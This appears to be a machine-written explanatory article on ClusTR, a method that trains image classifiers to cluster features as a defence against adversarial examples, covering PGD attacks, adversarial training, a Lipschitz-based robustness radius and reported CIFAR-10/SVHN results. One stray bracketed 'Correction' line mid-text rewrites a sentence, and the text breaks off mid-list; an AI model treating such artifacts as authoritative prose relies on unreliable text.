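# ClusTR: training neural networks to cluster their features as a defence against adversarial examples

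## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and clustered features

ClusTR (Clustering Training for Robustness) is a method for training image classifiers so that small, deliberate changes to a picture are less likely to fool them. Motasem Alfarra, Juan C. Pérez, Adel Bibi, Ali Thabet, Pablo Arbeláez and Bernard Ghanem posted a preprint in June 2020 with the method's name in its title. The published version, *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021), appeared at the British Machine Vision Conference (BMVC). King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia funded the work, and Alfarra did his doctorate there under Ghanem.

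Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, has withstood serious attacks better than any other defence. ClusTR, in its basic form, trains on clean images only. It tries to protect the network by gathering its internal representations of images into tight clusters, each belonging to one class, with wide gaps between classes. Whether this should work depends on how the attacks operate and on how adversarial training changes a network.

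### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Often a person cannot see the change. Without a limit, an attacker could change the whole picture, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make.

There are two common ways to measure a change to an image. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. CIFAR-10, the most common test set in this field, holds 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. Changing every value in a picture by the full 8 steps gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, if pixel values are scaled to run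 from 0 to 1. An l2 budget of that size would also allow three values to switch from one end of the scale to the other, which the l-infinity budget forbids. A budget in one norm therefore does not translate directly into a budget in the other.

The standard way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. The attacker starts from the image plus some random noise within the budget. The next move is to compute the gradient of the classifier's loss (the error score that training tries to make small) with respect to the pixel values; the gradient gives, for each value, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. In the l-infinity version the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts every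 pixel value by a small fixed amount α in that direction. Any value that has strayed outside the budget goes back to the nearest permitted one, which is the "projection". Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats:

x(next) = Π[ x(now) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x(now), y)) ]

Here y is the true label, L the loss and Π the projection. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and a budget ε of 8, so a pixel value can reach the edge of the budget in four steps and has three left in which it can move back. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

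Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They did not rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradient methods fail to find. They ran this check on ordinary networks and on networks trained against PGD, so a network trained another way needs its own check.

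### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made afresh as training goes along. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the worst permitted change δ for each image, as an attacker would, and PGD does this approximately. The outer part adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on those worst cases. PGD fools an undefended CIFAR-10 network essentially every time, so its robust accuracy is 0%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They called this "still far from satisfactory", but nearly every rival defence of the period did worse under a proper attack.

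Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Training against K steps therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that training on CIFAR-10 took 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, compared with 780 minutes without attacks. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, earlier teams had needed dozens of high-end graphics processors, in one case 128.

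Alfarra and colleagues compare ClusTR with three descendants of this method:

- Free adversarial training, from Shafahi and colleagues, uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It trains on the same small batch of images several times in a row, so that the perturbation has time to grow strong, and cuts the number of passes through the data to match.
- TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, splits the loss in two. One term rewards correct answers on clean images, the other penalises any difference between the prediction on an image and the prediction on its attacked version, and a weight sets the balance.
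- Adversarial training with ImageNet pre-training, from Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, first trains a network adversarially on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A short round of adversarial training on the target dataset follows, five epochs (passes through the data) in their CIFAR experiments.

The Free method complicates the case for avoiding attacks during training. Shafahi and colleagues used it to train a robust CIFAR-10 network in 785 minutes, almost the same as the 780 minutes they needed for ordinary training. But that baseline was slow. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that ordinary CIFAR-10 training can take minutes, while the Free method ran for more than ten hours. Researchers still use the Free method, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), and *SORA* (2026) continues the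 search for adversarial training that needs less computation.

Adversarial training also lowers natural accuracy. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% when they trained it on clean images, about eight points more than with adversarial training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification task in which some such loss is unavoidable. Each input has one strong signal that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak signals that each lean only slightly towards the label on average. A classifier that averages the weak signals is more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can reverse their lean by shifting each one away from the label by twice its average lean, and accuracy then falls below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong signal scores 95% with or without this attack. Tsipras and colleagues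 prove that any classifier with 99% natural accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy. The task is artificial, but it makes it plausible that a robust network has to learn different features from its data than an ordinary one does.

### What robust networks learn

Most layers of a deep classifier turn an image into a vector of numbers, called its features, and a simple last layer picks a class from that vector. The network represents two images as similar if their features lie close together.

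Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks highlight parts of an image that matter to people. They suggested that adversarial training forces a network to ignore tiny pixel changes, as people do, so it relies on more of the features that people use.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one photograph until its features matched those of another. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked almost exactly like the original, whereas with an adversarially trained network it came to resemble the second photograph. They also repeated the exercise with a cap on the l2 norm of the alteration. A small alteration was enough to bring the ordinary network's features close to the target, but the robust network's features did not come close until the cap was far above the budget used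 in training. This second result seems more important for ClusTR because it concerns how far features move when the input changes.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "This second result is the more important one for ClusTR, because it concerns how far features travel when the input moves."]

None of this measures whether the features of a class form a cluster. Alfarra and colleagues start from the observation about human perception and treat clustering by class as a concrete form of it. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) later provided more direct evidence in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*. They averaged the features of each class and measured the distances between the averages. In adversarially trained networks, the animal classes of CIFAR-10 lay near one another, as did the non-animal classes, and this grouping was clearer than in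 ordinary networks. The errors caused by PGD attacks matched the grouping, with the predicted class often changing from one animal to another but almost never from a vehicle to an animal.

That fits the idea that distance between groups protects against adversarial examples. But here related classes sit close together, whereas ClusTR aims for a somewhat different clustering, with each class tight and well apart from all others. When Bai and colleagues strengthened the grouping by adding a penalty to adversarial training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, rose only slightly, from 46.58% to 47.21% at the best point in training.

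### The converse question

If robust training produces meaningful, clustered features, then training for clustered features might produce robustness. Alfarra and colleagues set out to test this. If it works, a network could gain protection without generating attacks during training. This would also avoid a problem found by Mądry and colleagues, whose networks trained on FGSM examples at the larger perturbation budgets learned to handle those examples but remained defenceless against PGD.

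Adversarial training might produce both robustness and clustered features without either causing the other. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) provides some evidence for this. Neural collapse is an extreme form of clustering, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point. Adversarial training produced it strongly, on both clean and attacked images, but TRADES, which also yields robust networks, did not produce it. Ordinary networks show neural collapse too, yet PGD attacks defeat them. So tight clusters are neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. They don't limit how far an attacker can move an image's features, and they help little if a tiny change to the input moves those features into another cluster.

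Other results are more encouraging. Tsipras and colleagues obtained a robust linear classifier of handwritten digits without adversarial training, by restricting it to the inputs that correlate well with the label. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, later trained networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and the networks became significantly more robust. The reason for this link remains unclear, according to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), and gradients are not clusters, but the result shows that training a network to have a by-product of robust training can sometimes make it more robust.

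Methods for shaping features come from metric learning, which trains a network to give similar inputs nearby features and dissimilar inputs distant ones. A common choice of loss, the triplet loss, compares an image (the anchor) with a second image of the same class and a third of another class. The loss is zero when the anchor's features are closer to those of the second image than to those of the third by at least a set margin.

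*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) is the closest earlier work, and applied this loss to attacked images. Mao and colleagues had plotted the features of an undefended network and found that those of attacked truck pictures lay among those of birds. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so they are only suggestive, but they illustrate the worry that an attack can move features too far. Mao and colleagues therefore used an adversarial example as the anchor, and trained the network to move its features towards its true class and away from the nearest image of a wrong class. Their training still has to run PGD to make the anchors.

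Alfarra and colleagues drop that requirement, and their paper makes three contributions. First, for classifiers that assign an input to the nearest cluster, it guarantees a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Second, it uses the quantities in that guarantee to design ClusTR, a training method that needs no attacks. Third, it reports experiments in which networks trained with ClusTR withstand PGD better than those trained with Free adversarial training, and improve further when ClusTR is combined with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute.

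## How far an input can move before its nearest cluster changes

A clustering-based classifier stores cluster centres, which are points in feature space that each belong to a class, and gives an input the class of the centre nearest to the input's features. This replaces the usual last layer, which picks a class from the features. With one cluster per class, each centre can be the mean of the features of that class's training images.

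Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *ClusTR*, prove their guarantee for such classifiers, and the published version of the paper repeats it as Proposition 1. The guarantee rests on one assumption about the network, that there is a limit to how far its features can move when its input moves. If f(x) stands for the features of an input x, the Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

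‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs, with both distances in the l2 norm. If L is 3, a change of length 0.1 to the picture moves the features by at most 0.3.

Take two classes with one centre each, and let m₁ be the centre nearest to f(x) and m₂ the other one. Proposition 1 guarantees that the class stays the same under any perturbation δ for which

‖δ‖ < ( ‖f(x) − m₂‖² − ‖f(x) − m₁‖² ) / ( 2 L ‖m₂ − m₁‖ )

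The right-hand side is the robustness radius.

### The proof and an example

Call the numerator S(x). Multiplying out the two squares gives

S(x) = 2⟨f(x), m₁ − m₂⟩ + ‖m₂‖² − ‖m₁‖²

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The term ‖f(x)‖² occurs in both squares and cancels, so S is linear in the features. It is positive when the features are nearer to m₁ and negative when they are nearer to m₂. The boundary between the classes, where S is zero, is therefore flat (a straight line if the features have two dimensions, a plane if they have three). It cuts the segment between the two centres in the middle, at right angles.

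Now add δ to the input. S changes by 2⟨f(x+δ) − f(x), m₁ − m₂⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of an inner product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so S falls by at most 2‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖ · ‖m₂ − m₁‖. It falls by that much only if the features head straight for the boundary. And the features move by at most L‖δ‖, which gives

S(x+δ) ≥ S(x) − 2L‖δ‖ · ‖m₂ − m₁‖

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖δ‖ is below the radius, and that completes the proof.

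Suppose m₁ is at (0, 0), m₂ is at (4, 0), f(x) is at (1, 0) and L = 1. The squared distances from f(x) to m₂ and m₁ are 9 and 1, so the numerator is 8. The denominator is 2 × 1 × 4 = 8, so the radius is 1. This matches the geometry, because the boundary between the clusters is the vertical line through (2, 0), one unit from f(x), and with L = 1 the features can't move further than the input does. With L = 10, the guaranteed radius would be only 0.1.

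So the radius is the distance from the features to the boundary, divided by L. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use the same distance formula for classifiers that compare a picture directly with stored examples, and credit it to a 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues. Dividing by L turns the guarantee about features into one about pixels. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove the general version, which they call "somewhat trivial" but highly useful. They show that if the final stage tolerates any feature change of size ε, the whole classifier tolerates any input change of size ε/L.

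The guarantee covers only the answer's stability, not its correctness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, points out that a confidently wrong classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose radius exceeds a stated value.

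### Where the bound is tight and where it is loose

Alfarra and colleagues describe the radius as tight, which is true in the sense that L and the positions of the features and centres are not enough to guarantee a larger one. For example, if a network just multiplies its input by L, a perturbation as long as the radius and aimed straight at the boundary moves the features exactly onto it, so any larger guarantee would be false for this network.

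For another network with the same L, the nearest adversarial example may be much further away. L is the greatest stretch anywhere in the input space, and the network may be far less sensitive around a particular photograph. A change in its most sensitive direction may also move the features parallel to the boundary rather than towards the other centre. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, while the proposition covers perturbations that take them outside that range. Voráček and Hein obtain larger radii for their own classifiers by excluding these perturbations.

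L is also hard to compute in practice. Khan and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no known method is fast in general. The product of the separate layers' constants is an upper bound that is easier to compute, but it is usually far too high. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10 and the product is 100, but the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using 100 would make the radius a hundred times too small. An estimate that is too low is worse, because it makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues warn that a common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below.

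### More than two centres

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the result has to cover more than two centres. In general, it is not enough to look only at the centre nearest to the features and the nearest centre of any other class, although Alfarra and colleagues argue in their main text that it is.

Suppose L = 1, the features are at (0, 0), the centre of their own class is at (1, 0), and the centres of two other classes are at (2, 0) and (−2.1, 0). For the nearer of these two, (2, 0), the formula gives a radius of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. For the slightly more distant one, (−2.1, 0), it gives (4.41 − 1)/6.2 = 0.55. If the features move 0.6 to the left, they are 1.6 from their own centre and 1.5 from the one on the left, so the class changes well within the radius of 1.5 calculated from the nearer centre. The centre at (2, 0) gives a larger radius because moving towards it at first also means moving towards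 the correct centre.

This can be fixed by computing the radius against every centre of every other class and keeping the smallest, as Voráček and Hein do. With ten classes and two clusters each, this takes 18 short calculations, so the idea behind ClusTR still works. The proof in the published version's appendix covers only the case of two centres.

Voráček and Hein also give a bound that needs only two distances, d₁ to the nearest centre of the input's own class and d₂ to the nearest centre of any other class. When the features move by r, no distance changes by more than r, so the class stays the same as long as d₁ + r < d₂ − r, which means r < (d₂ − d₁)/2. In the example this gives 0.5, just under the correct 0.55. The bound is never larger than the minimum over all rival centres, and it equals the two-centre formula when the features lie on the segment between the centres.

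ClusTR's image classifiers also depart from the strict nearest-centre rule. Each class has two clusters, and each centre adds to its class's total a weight that shrinks with distance. The classifier picks the class with the largest total, so two fairly close centres of one class can outweigh the single nearest centre of another. The proposition does not cover that case. This probably matters little in practice, because when Alfarra and colleagues varied how many of the nearest centres count, accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) changed by only about three percentage points.

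### From a larger numerator to a larger radius

The step from the proposition to the training method is harder to defend. Alfarra and colleagues want training to enlarge the radius of every training image. They state that the radius is inversely proportional to L and that earlier work used this to make networks more robust, but they try to increase the numerator instead. Their loss, Magnet Loss, pulls features towards a centre of their own class and pushes them away from centres of other classes. It contains no term that limits L.

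Moving the centres further apart would increase the radius if L stayed the same. In the first example, moving m₂ from (4, 0) to (8, 0) raises the numerator from 8 to 48, and with L = 1 the radius grows from 1 to 3. But suppose the network can only put the second centre there by becoming four times as sensitive, so that L = 4. The numerator is still 48, but the denominator is now 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, so the radius is 0.75, smaller than the original 1.

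L can be expected to increase somewhat as classes move apart. If two pictures of different classes are 5 apart in pixel space and training places their features 50 apart, L is at least 10. In the extreme case, a network multiplies all its features by ten, and the radius stays the same because its numerator and denominator both grow a hundredfold. Magnet Loss does not reward this change, since it measures distances relative to the average spread of the clusters. It does reward widening the gaps relative to that spread, which a network can do by becoming more sensitive to small differences between pictures.

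Khan and colleagues saw signs of this in training. They penalised the network whenever the features of a slightly noisy copy of a picture were too far from those of the original. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the penalty rose over the first five to ten epochs before it fell, and they attribute the rise to the network spreading its classes apart. Such sensitivity would also explain why small attacks made features "leap" between tight clusters in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network scored the winning class for a CIFAR-10 picture 10.2 above the runner-up, but a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate that lead. A network designed to have L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 for the same picture.

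ClusTR may still enlarge the radius. A larger numerator helps whenever the denominator grows more slowly, and it is reasonable to try a loss that improves one factor of a bound. But whether the denominator does grow more slowly can't be determined from the proposition and has to be measured.

Holding L down also shrinks the distances between centres, so the radius is a ratio of two quantities that fall together, and at L = 0 every picture has the same features. Khan and colleagues combine a nearest-centre classifier with a penalty on L, and their experiments show how hard it is to get the balance right on photographs. They set a limit of 0.032 on the stretch, but on CIFAR-10 the average over sampled pairs of pictures was 0.081 and 95% of the pairs exceeded the limit, so they do not present ε/L as a certified radius. The penalty also did not help on CIFAR-10 against an attack that looks for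 the smallest change that alters the class. The average l2 norm of that change was 0.194 both with and without the penalty. On MNIST, where the network came much closer to respecting the limit, the penalty raised the average from 1.57 to 2.93.

### Which radii the experiments measured

Alfarra and colleagues computed radii from the proposition only for a small network with three layers and 20 hidden units. They used two artificial datasets, each with two classes, and assigned one cluster to each class. They trained one version of the network with Magnet Loss from a random start and the other with ClusTR, which begins with a period of ordinary training (the "warm start"). Both versions reached 99% accuracy, but the ClusTR version had higher certified accuracy on both datasets as the required radius grew.

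This is evidence that the warm start enlarges the radius. The comparison doesn't test whether clustering does too, because both versions were trained to cluster. The paper reports no radii for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, where the classifier is an 18-layer network with 512 features.

The evidence on those datasets comes from PGD attacks with an l-infinity budget, usually 8/255, whereas the proposition limits the l2 norm. An l2 guarantee would need a radius of about 1.74 to cover every change that 8/255 allows to a CIFAR-10 picture. One could instead define L by comparing l2 movement in the features with l-infinity movement in the input. The same proof would work, but the new constant could be up to about 55 times as large as the old one (the square root of 3,072, the number of values in a picture). Alfarra and colleagues read their PGD results as support for the theory. The results are compatible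 with it, but a network can withstand PGD without having a guaranteed radius anywhere near 1.74, and the paper gives no estimate of L that would connect the PGD results to that radius.

### What can be certified on CIFAR-10 now

Researchers who want usable radii today generally build the limit on L into the network. They usually set L = 1 for every layer, so the product of the layers' constants is also 1. Orthogonal weight matrices achieve this for the linear layers because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The layers between them apply simple functions that never increase distances, such as the absolute value. The training loss then rewards a large lead of the correct class over the runner-up. Since L is known, the radius can be computed from this lead with one pass through the network.

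*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a recent network of this kind and compares it with earlier ones, including BRONet (Lai et al., 2025). The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last three columns are certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Network | Training data | Natural accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
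|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 only | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 only | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | with generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Much of the improvement at the largest radius comes from the extra pictures made by an image generator. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement showing that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each equal gain needs more new pictures than the last.

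The largest radius in the table, 0.42, is only about a quarter of the 1.74 needed to cover the usual l-infinity budget. Converted to the l-infinity norm, it covers a change of just under 2/255 to every pixel value. Yang and colleagues reached state-of-the-art certified l-infinity robustness by converting l2 guarantees, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Their l2 guarantees came from randomised smoothing, the main alternative to Lipschitz networks. Smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any existing classifier, but it needs many passes through the network for each picture, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

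## The clustering loss, the training procedure and the reported results

The loss that ClusTR uses, Magnet Loss, comes from metric learning, where Rippel and colleagues introduced it in 2016.

### Magnet Loss

For one image x, the loss is

loss(x) = { α + ‖f(x) − μ(x)‖² / 2σ² + log Σ exp( −‖f(x) − μ‖² / 2σ² ) }₊

where the sum runs over all centres μ of the other classes. Training lowers the average of this over the training images.

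The second term pulls x towards μ(x), the centre of its cluster, which is normally the nearest centre of its own class. This term grows with the squared distance between them. The third term pushes x away from the centres of other classes. Each of those centres adds to the sum, but the exponential falls so quickly with distance that the nearest ones contribute almost all of it. No term pushes x away from the other clusters of its own class, so a class can split into groups of pictures that look different.

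The loss divides each squared distance by 2σ², where σ² is the average squared distance between the training features and their own centres.

With a single rival centre, the pull and push terms of the loss add up to −S(x)/2σ², where S(x) is the numerator of the robustness radius. Lowering the loss therefore raises S(x) relative to the spread of the clusters.

The margin α sets how much closer an image must be to its own centre than to the rival centres. The braces with the plus sign turn any negative total into zero, so an image stops contributing to the loss once it meets this margin. Alfarra and colleagues tried a range of values for α and settled on 12.5 for CIFAR-10. With that value, the loss reaches zero when the exponential for the image's own centre is about 270,000 times the sum of the exponentials for all the rivals. For an image at distance σ from its own centre and equidistant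 from all 18 rival centres, this means the rivals must be at least 5.6σ away. Without the cut-off, the network could keep lowering the average loss by moving such images even further from their rivals, and neglect the difficult ones.

Taha, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Standard Classification Architectures Through a Ranking Regularizer*, write the same loss as the logarithm of a ratio and raise two objections to it. Maintaining several clusters per class takes a lot of computation, because it means clustering all the training images again after each epoch. A fixed number of clusters per class also works poorly for datasets whose classes differ greatly in size. The second objection doesn't affect CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, whose classes are all the same size.

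### The prediction rule

To classify an image, the network adds up the same exponentials for each class:

p(c) = Σ(centres of c) exp( −‖f(x) − μ‖² / 2σ² ) / Σ(all centres) exp( −‖f(x) − μ‖² / 2σ² )

This soft rule picks the class with the largest p(c), which can differ from the class picked by the hard nearest-centre rule in the guarantee. Suppose that, with squared distances measured in units of 2σ², class A has one centre at 1.0 and another far away, while class B has two centres at 1.2. The hard rule picks A, but the soft rule picks B because it gives A a weight of 0.37 and B a weight of 0.60.

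If only the nearest centre counts, the soft rule becomes the hard one. Alfarra and colleagues report that their strongest version of ClusTR still outperformed all the methods they compared it with under PGD in that setting. This supports the theory less than it appears to, because with one centre in the formula, the nearest class always gets a probability of exactly 1, and PGD has no gradient to follow unless the attacker computes it from a softer rule.

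### Training, step by step

Alfarra and colleagues first train a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They end this warm start when test accuracy reaches 90% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, or 75% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Then they remove the last layer and fine-tune the rest with Magnet Loss at a low learning rate. Fine-tuning takes 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 60 on CIFAR-100. (For SVHN, the main text gives 30 and the appendix 60.)

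After every epoch, the k-means algorithm recomputes the centres of each class's two clusters. It assigns each feature vector to the closest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. A variant called k-means++ chooses starting centres that tend to be far apart. Each training batch contains 20 images from each of 12 clusters. Because images are sampled by cluster, some appear several times in an epoch and others not at all.

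The warm start is meant to save time, because Magnet Loss converges slowly from random weights. On CIFAR-10, the warm start cut training time from 106 minutes to 83.

### Adding a cheap form of adversarial training

Up to this point the network has seen only clean images. Alfarra and colleagues also tried a version with an extra term based on TRADES:

total loss = Magnet Loss + λ · CE( p(x_adv), p(x) )

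CE is the cross-entropy between the soft predictions for the attacked image x_adv and for the clean image x. Its weight λ is 8 on CIFAR-10, 9.7 on SVHN and 2 on CIFAR-100.

QTRADES is named for its quick way of making x_adv. It adds uniform random noise of up to ε to each pixel value, takes a single PGD step that increases the difference between the two predictions, and returns the result to the permitted range. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps in TRADES. They also started from a slightly shifted image, because the difference is at its minimum at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero.

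Training against a single-step attack risks the failure that Mądry and colleagues saw with FGSM, which *SORA* calls catastrophic overfitting. QTRADES seems to have avoided this, since a network trained with QTRADES alone kept 44% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

### The results

Alfarra and colleagues attacked their networks using PGD with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten random restarts per image. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the columns marked "attacked", the first number is for 20 PGD steps and the second for 100.

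| Training | CIFAR-10 natural | SVHN natural | CIFAR-100 natural | CIFAR-10 attacked | SVHN attacked | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 98.38 | 78.84 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Magnet Loss, no warm start | 83.14 | 91.95 | – | 23.71 / 22.54 | 40.73 / 38.59 | – |
| ClusTR | 87.34 | 94.28 | – | 49.04 / 47.76 | 50.78 / 50.77 | – |
| Free adversarial training | 85.96 | 86.98 | 62.13 | 46.33 / 46.19 | 46.52 / 46.06 | 25.88 / 25.58 |
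| TRADES | 84.92 | 91.63 | 55.36 | 56.61 / 56.43 | 57.45 / 55.28 | 28.11 / 27.96 |
| Adversarial training with pre-training | 87.30 | 85.12 | 59.23 | 57.40 / 57.20 | 47.18 / 46.72 | 34.22 / 33.91 |
| QTRADES alone | 81.07 | 86.36 | – | 44.18 / 43.42 | 43.05 / 42.24 | – |
| ClusTR + QTRADES | 91.03 | 95.06 | 69.25 | 74.44 / 74.04 | 84.76 / 84.75 | 52.47 / 52.40 |

In the preprint's abstract, Alfarra and colleagues write that ClusTR outperforms adversarially trained networks by up to 4%, by which they mean networks trained with Free adversarial training. ClusTR leads these networks on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage points at 20 steps and 1.6 at 100, and on SVHN by 4.3 and 4.7. TRADES beats plain ClusTR at 20 steps by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on SVHN. Adversarial training with pre-training is 8.4 points ahead of ClusTR on CIFAR-10 but 3.6 points behind it on SVHN.

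Even so, raising accuracy under attack from 0% to 49% without training the network on adversarial examples would be a considerable achievement, if the figure holds up under better attacks.

The warm start matters far more than its original purpose suggests. It raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.71% to 49.04%, even though ordinary training alone gives a network no robust accuracy. Worse training overall hardly explains this 25-point gap, because the network without a warm start is only about four points lower in natural accuracy. The theory about clusters doesn't predict the gap either, since both networks train on the same clustering loss.

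ClusTR gains the most when combined with QTRADES, a form of adversarial training. At 20 steps, the combination is ahead of the best competing method by 17.0 points on CIFAR-10, 27.3 on SVHN and 18.3 on CIFAR-100. It reaches 74.04% on CIFAR-10, where neither half of the method reaches 50% alone. Natural accuracy also rises, from 87.34% for plain ClusTR to 91.03%, although adversarial training usually lowers it. It is unclear why the two help each other so much. An attack that Alfarra and colleagues aimed at Magnet Loss reduced the 74.04% to 66.52%.

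Training the combined method took 115 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 147 for Free adversarial training and 534 for TRADES. On SVHN it took 192 minutes, about a quarter of the 763 for TRADES but nearly eight times the 25 for Free. Even plain ClusTR took longer than Free on SVHN, at 52 minutes.

### Where the rivals' numbers come from

Alfarra and colleagues evidently copied most of the CIFAR-10 figures for competing methods from the original papers, which used much wider networks than ResNet-18. The figures for Free adversarial training exactly match those of Shafahi and colleagues on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the row for ordinary training matches theirs too. TRADES and the pre-trained network also use wide architectures.

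The attacks also differed. For Free adversarial training, the 20-step figure comes from an attack with ten restarts, while Shafahi and colleagues list the 100-step figure without restarts. The table lists 56.43% for TRADES under 100 steps, but that result comes from a 1,000-step attack. Hendrycks and colleagues measured their 57.4% and 57.2% without restarts. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts gave 52.9% on 1,000 of the test images. The table's natural accuracy of 87.3% matches their network without pre-training, while their pre-trained network had 87.1%.

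These differences mostly favour the rival methods, because wider networks tend to gain more from adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES on CIFAR-10, which make a fairer comparison. The most robust of these had a robust accuracy of 50.64% under 20-step PGD and a natural accuracy of 81.72%, so it was 1.6 points more robust than plain ClusTR but 5.6 points less accurate on clean images. Two networks trained with less weight on robustness had natural accuracies of 87.11% and 87.50%, close to ClusTR's 87.34%, and robust accuracies of 44.17% and 43.37%. For the same size of network and about the same natural accuracy, plain ClusTR was therefore roughly five points more robust under PGD, a better result than the table suggests.

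The training times and the accuracies probably come from different networks. Shafahi and colleagues needed 785 minutes to train the wide network behind the Free accuracies, and a different graphics processor is unlikely to explain a drop to 147 minutes.

### Is it the clustering that helps?

Alfarra and colleagues tested whether a network has to learn its clusters through a special loss. They took a ResNet-18 that had reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, ran k-means on its features and classified the test images with the soft rule. Accuracy fell to 21.6%. An attack can only lower that, so they conclude that clustering has to be part of the training.

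This is hard to reconcile with neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that ordinary networks form class clusters on their own if training continues long after they label every training image correctly. Besides the shrinking of each class's features towards a point, *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes three other parts of the process:

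- The class means end up equally far from the overall mean and at equal angles to one another, as wide as possible. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.
- The weights of the last layer line up with the class means.
- The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the features.

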